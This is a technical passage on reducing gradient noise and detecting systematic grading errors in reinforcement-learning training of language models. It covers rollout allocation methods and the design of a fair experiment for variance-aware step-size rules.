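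Gradients can show whether such a fault pushes the policy in a consistent direction, but comparing gradients from two random halves of the batch is a weak test. This test measures the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, each computed from 32 prompts. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* gives the expected cosine between a batch gradient and the true one as 1/√(1 + ν/B) for an unbiased method, where B is the number of rollouts and ν is the gradient noise scale. The noise in the two halves is nearly perpendicular, so the expected cosine between their gradients is the square of this, 1/(1 + ν/B).

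With 256 rollouts in each half and the noise scale of about 14,300 from the learning-rate experiment, a healthy batch would give a cosine of only 0.018 between the two halves' gradients. If the noise covers 1,000 independent directions, chance alone moves the cosine by about 0.03. Averaging over many random splits of the same batch reduces this random variation by at most 30%.

Gradient comparisons need many samples. *GradAlign* (2026), a paper on selecting training data by gradient direction, estimated the same set of cosines twice with different random seeds. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.30 with 32 answers per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) held the policy and three small batches of prompts fixed, drew new rollouts 64 times, and subtracted the noise that remained in the average gradient.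 That protocol is sound but takes too much compute to run on every suspicious batch.

A better test uses the grades already collected. For each half of the batch, the engineer computes the gradient once with the training grades and once with the trusted grades, then subtracts one from the other to get an error vector. Both gradients use the same rollouts, so the subtraction cancels most of the sampling noise and leaves the effect of the grading errors. Suppose the error vectors of the two halves have a cosine of 0.2, while reversing the same number of verdicts at random gives cosines between −0.06 and 0.06. The grading errors are then pushing the policy in a shared direction, and averaging over more prompts will not remove their effect.

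The remedy is to correct the checker, leave out the 12 prompts until it is fixed, and reload the earlier checkpoint together with the optimiser's running averages. A smaller step on this batch would only have delayed the damage, because the same prompts would come up again.

### What the simpler remedies reduce

When the noise is random, an engineer can reduce it without any variance-aware rule. For N prompts, G rollouts per prompt and k independent grades per rollout, the variance of the update along any one direction is roughly

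(1/N) · [ b + (w + e/k)/G ]

where b comes from differences between prompts, w from chance in sampling answers, and e from random grading errors. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* derives this formula without the grading term. Errors that follow a shared rule lie outside it, and none of the remedies below reduces them.

Suppose that in a run with 64 prompts, 8 rollouts and one grade each, prompts account for 40% of the variance, sampling for 40% and grading for 20%. A grade from a model judge costs as much as a rollout. Doubling the compute then has these effects, with the original variance set to 100:

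| Use of the extra compute | Prompts | Sampling | Grading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| 128 prompts | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 16 rollouts per prompt | 40 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Three grades per rollout | 40 | 40 | 7 | 87 |
| Half the learning rate, twice the steps | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |

The last row gives the noise accumulated over the same amount of progress. With learning rate η and T steps, progress is proportional to ηT and accumulated noise variance to η²T. Halving η and doubling T therefore leaves progress unchanged and halves the noise variance, as doubling the number of prompts does. A lower learning rate can also prevent overshooting. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that a step that is safe for some prompts can be too long for others.

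Doubling the batch without raising the learning rate reduces noise but slows learning per rollout. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, going from 128 to 256 prompts at a fixed learning rate increased the number of rollouts needed to reach 77% accuracy by 67%. When the learning rate was also raised by a factor of √2, the larger batch needed the same number of rollouts as the smaller one, and training took 20% less time because larger batches used the hardware better. A comparison that changes the batch size but not the learning rate therefore understates how well the larger batch can perform.

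Whether more prompts beat larger groups depends on the data and the compute budget. The same paper compared 128 prompts × 8 rollouts with 64 × 16 and found similar learning curves and gradient norms. Differences between prompts probably contributed little noise there, since the researchers had removed problems that the model always or never solved. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* measured a larger advantage from more prompts when the data mixed several domains. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models and found that the best group size increased with the compute budget.

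Repeated grading looks weak in the table, but it can make individual rewards more accurate, which extra prompts cannot. If a judge errs independently 10% of the time, the majority of three verdicts is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The chance that a group of eight wrong answers contains a false positive then falls from 57% to 20%. The benefit disappears if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

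Variance-aware scaling gives noisy batches less influence but leaves the noise within each batch unchanged, so it can help only if batches differ in reliability and the rule can identify the noisy ones. Suppose that all batches carry the same signal, but one in ten has nine times the normal noise variance. Multiplying the step on that batch by 1/9 lowers the ratio of accumulated noise variance to squared progress by 39%. Training without the rule would need 64% more rollouts to reach the same ratio. But if the rule shrinks the step on one batch in ten at random, the ratio is 9% higher than with no rule.

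### Allocating rollouts by predicted variance

Another option is to keep the number of rollouts fixed and distribute them unevenly. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, predict each prompt's success rate p before generating anything. Their method, VIP, bases the prediction on recent results for that prompt and for prompts with similar text. If each rollout's baseline is the mean reward of the others in its group, they show that a prompt with n rollouts contributes noise variance proportional to

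p(1 − p) / (n − 1)

The total variance is smallest when n − 1 is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). For two prompts with success rates of 50% and 10% and a budget of 16 rollouts, the best split is 10 and 6, which lowers the variance by only 6% compared with 8 and 8. If the harder prompt has a success rate of 1%, the best split is 13 and 3, and the variance falls by 31%. However, three rollouts have a 3% chance of including a correct answer to that prompt, compared with 8% for eight. The formula accounts only for noise, not for what the policy could learn from a rare success.

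VIP was tested with three models, two algorithms, two budgets and two editions of the AIME mathematics competition. The average accuracy of single answers rose in 19 of the 24 comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in two, with a mean gain of 2.1 points. Some of the largest gains were over a weak baseline. For example, one 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 3.4% to 9.7% on AIME 2024, but another algorithm had already reached 7.9% without VIP. VIP's prediction and allocation steps added about 1% to training time.

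Pilot-Commit, introduced in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026), measures success rates instead of predicting them. It generates a few pilot rollouts for three times as many prompts as it needs, keeps prompts with a pilot success rate between 12.5% and 75%, and generates the remaining rollouts for those. With 64 or 128 rollouts per prompt, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many rollouts as Pilot-Commit to reach the same accuracy. With 16 per prompt, the ratio was only 1.0 to 1.4 because the pilot used half of each prompt's rollout budget.

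The saving in time can be larger. On a 14-billion-parameter model, Pilot-Commit took 299 seconds per step and GRPO took 248, but Pilot-Commit reached the target in about 175 steps instead of 500. The step counts are taken at the first evaluation where each method reached the target, so one lucky evaluation can change them considerably.

Neither method separates real variance from grading noise, and Kim and colleagues name noisy rewards as an open problem. If the grader passes 5% of wrong answers, VIP would treat an unsolvable prompt as having a 5% success rate. After the first rollout, it would give that prompt 44% as many additional rollouts as a prompt with a 50% success rate. Pilot-Commit would keep 19% of such unsolvable prompts with 16 pilot rollouts and 34% with 8.

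### A fair test of variance-aware scaling

A variance-aware rule usually changes the average step size as well as its timing. An adaptive learning rate such as the one that Huang and colleagues tested need not have the same average as the fixed rate it competes with. To separate the two effects, a test needs five versions of the same training run:

- the unmodified algorithm, with a tuned learning rate;
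- the variance-aware rule, with the same amount of tuning;
- a constant step size equal to the rule's average;
- the rule's own scale factors, replayed in random order;
- the unmodified algorithm, with any extra compute the rule uses spent on more prompts.

The average step size should be measured as the change in the weights, since Adam and gradient clipping can undo a change in scale. All the factors should multiply the learning rate, so that the balance between the reward and any KL penalty is the same in every version.

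Each version should run under four grading conditions. The first uses the most accurate grader available. The second reverses a random 10% of verdicts. The third simulates a temporary fault by rejecting a fifth of correct answers in one batch out of twenty, which batch scaling should handle best. The fourth passes every answer that contains a particular phrase. Reward variance can't be used to detect that error once the phrase is common, so there is reason to doubt a rule that appears to fix it.

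The number of seeds, or independent repeats, depends on how much results vary between runs. Verma gives the standard formula for the number needed per version,

n ≈ 15.7 · σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With Verma's σ of 5 points, a 5-point gain needs 16 seeds and a 2-point gain needs about 99. With a σ of 0.5 points, close to what Fu and colleagues measured on mathematics, a one-point gain needs four. Five versions, four conditions and four seeds make 80 runs, which is realistic only for a small model. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* used 96 language-model runs for its comparison. Its long agent tasks had only one seed each, so the error bars there leave out the variation between training runs.

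Claims about stability need even more runs. If none of five runs collapses, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 45%. After ten runs without a collapse, the upper limit is 26%.

A separate grader should score the final policies on questions that nobody used for training or tuning. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 questions and 16 points with 36. Verma scored a checkpoint at 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions, but at 55.6% on 500. All versions should answer the same questions with the same generation settings. One of Verma's models gained 16.7 points over its starting point when it always chose the most probable token, but lost 23.6 points when it reasoned before answering.

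The researchers should write down what counts as failure before the first run. The rule fails if it does no better than the constant step size, because tuning the learning rate would then be enough. It also fails if the shuffled factors work equally well, because the timing of its small steps would then not matter. If using more prompts gives the same gain for the same compute, that remedy is better because it is simpler. If the rule loses more than one point with the accurate grader, it is not worth using in runs whose graders rarely fail.

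A training run can have a smoother reward curve and still stop improving. Verma's repository-repair project needed six versions before training was stable, and the last one ran steadily to step 146. By then its reward had plateaued because the tasks were too hard for the model.
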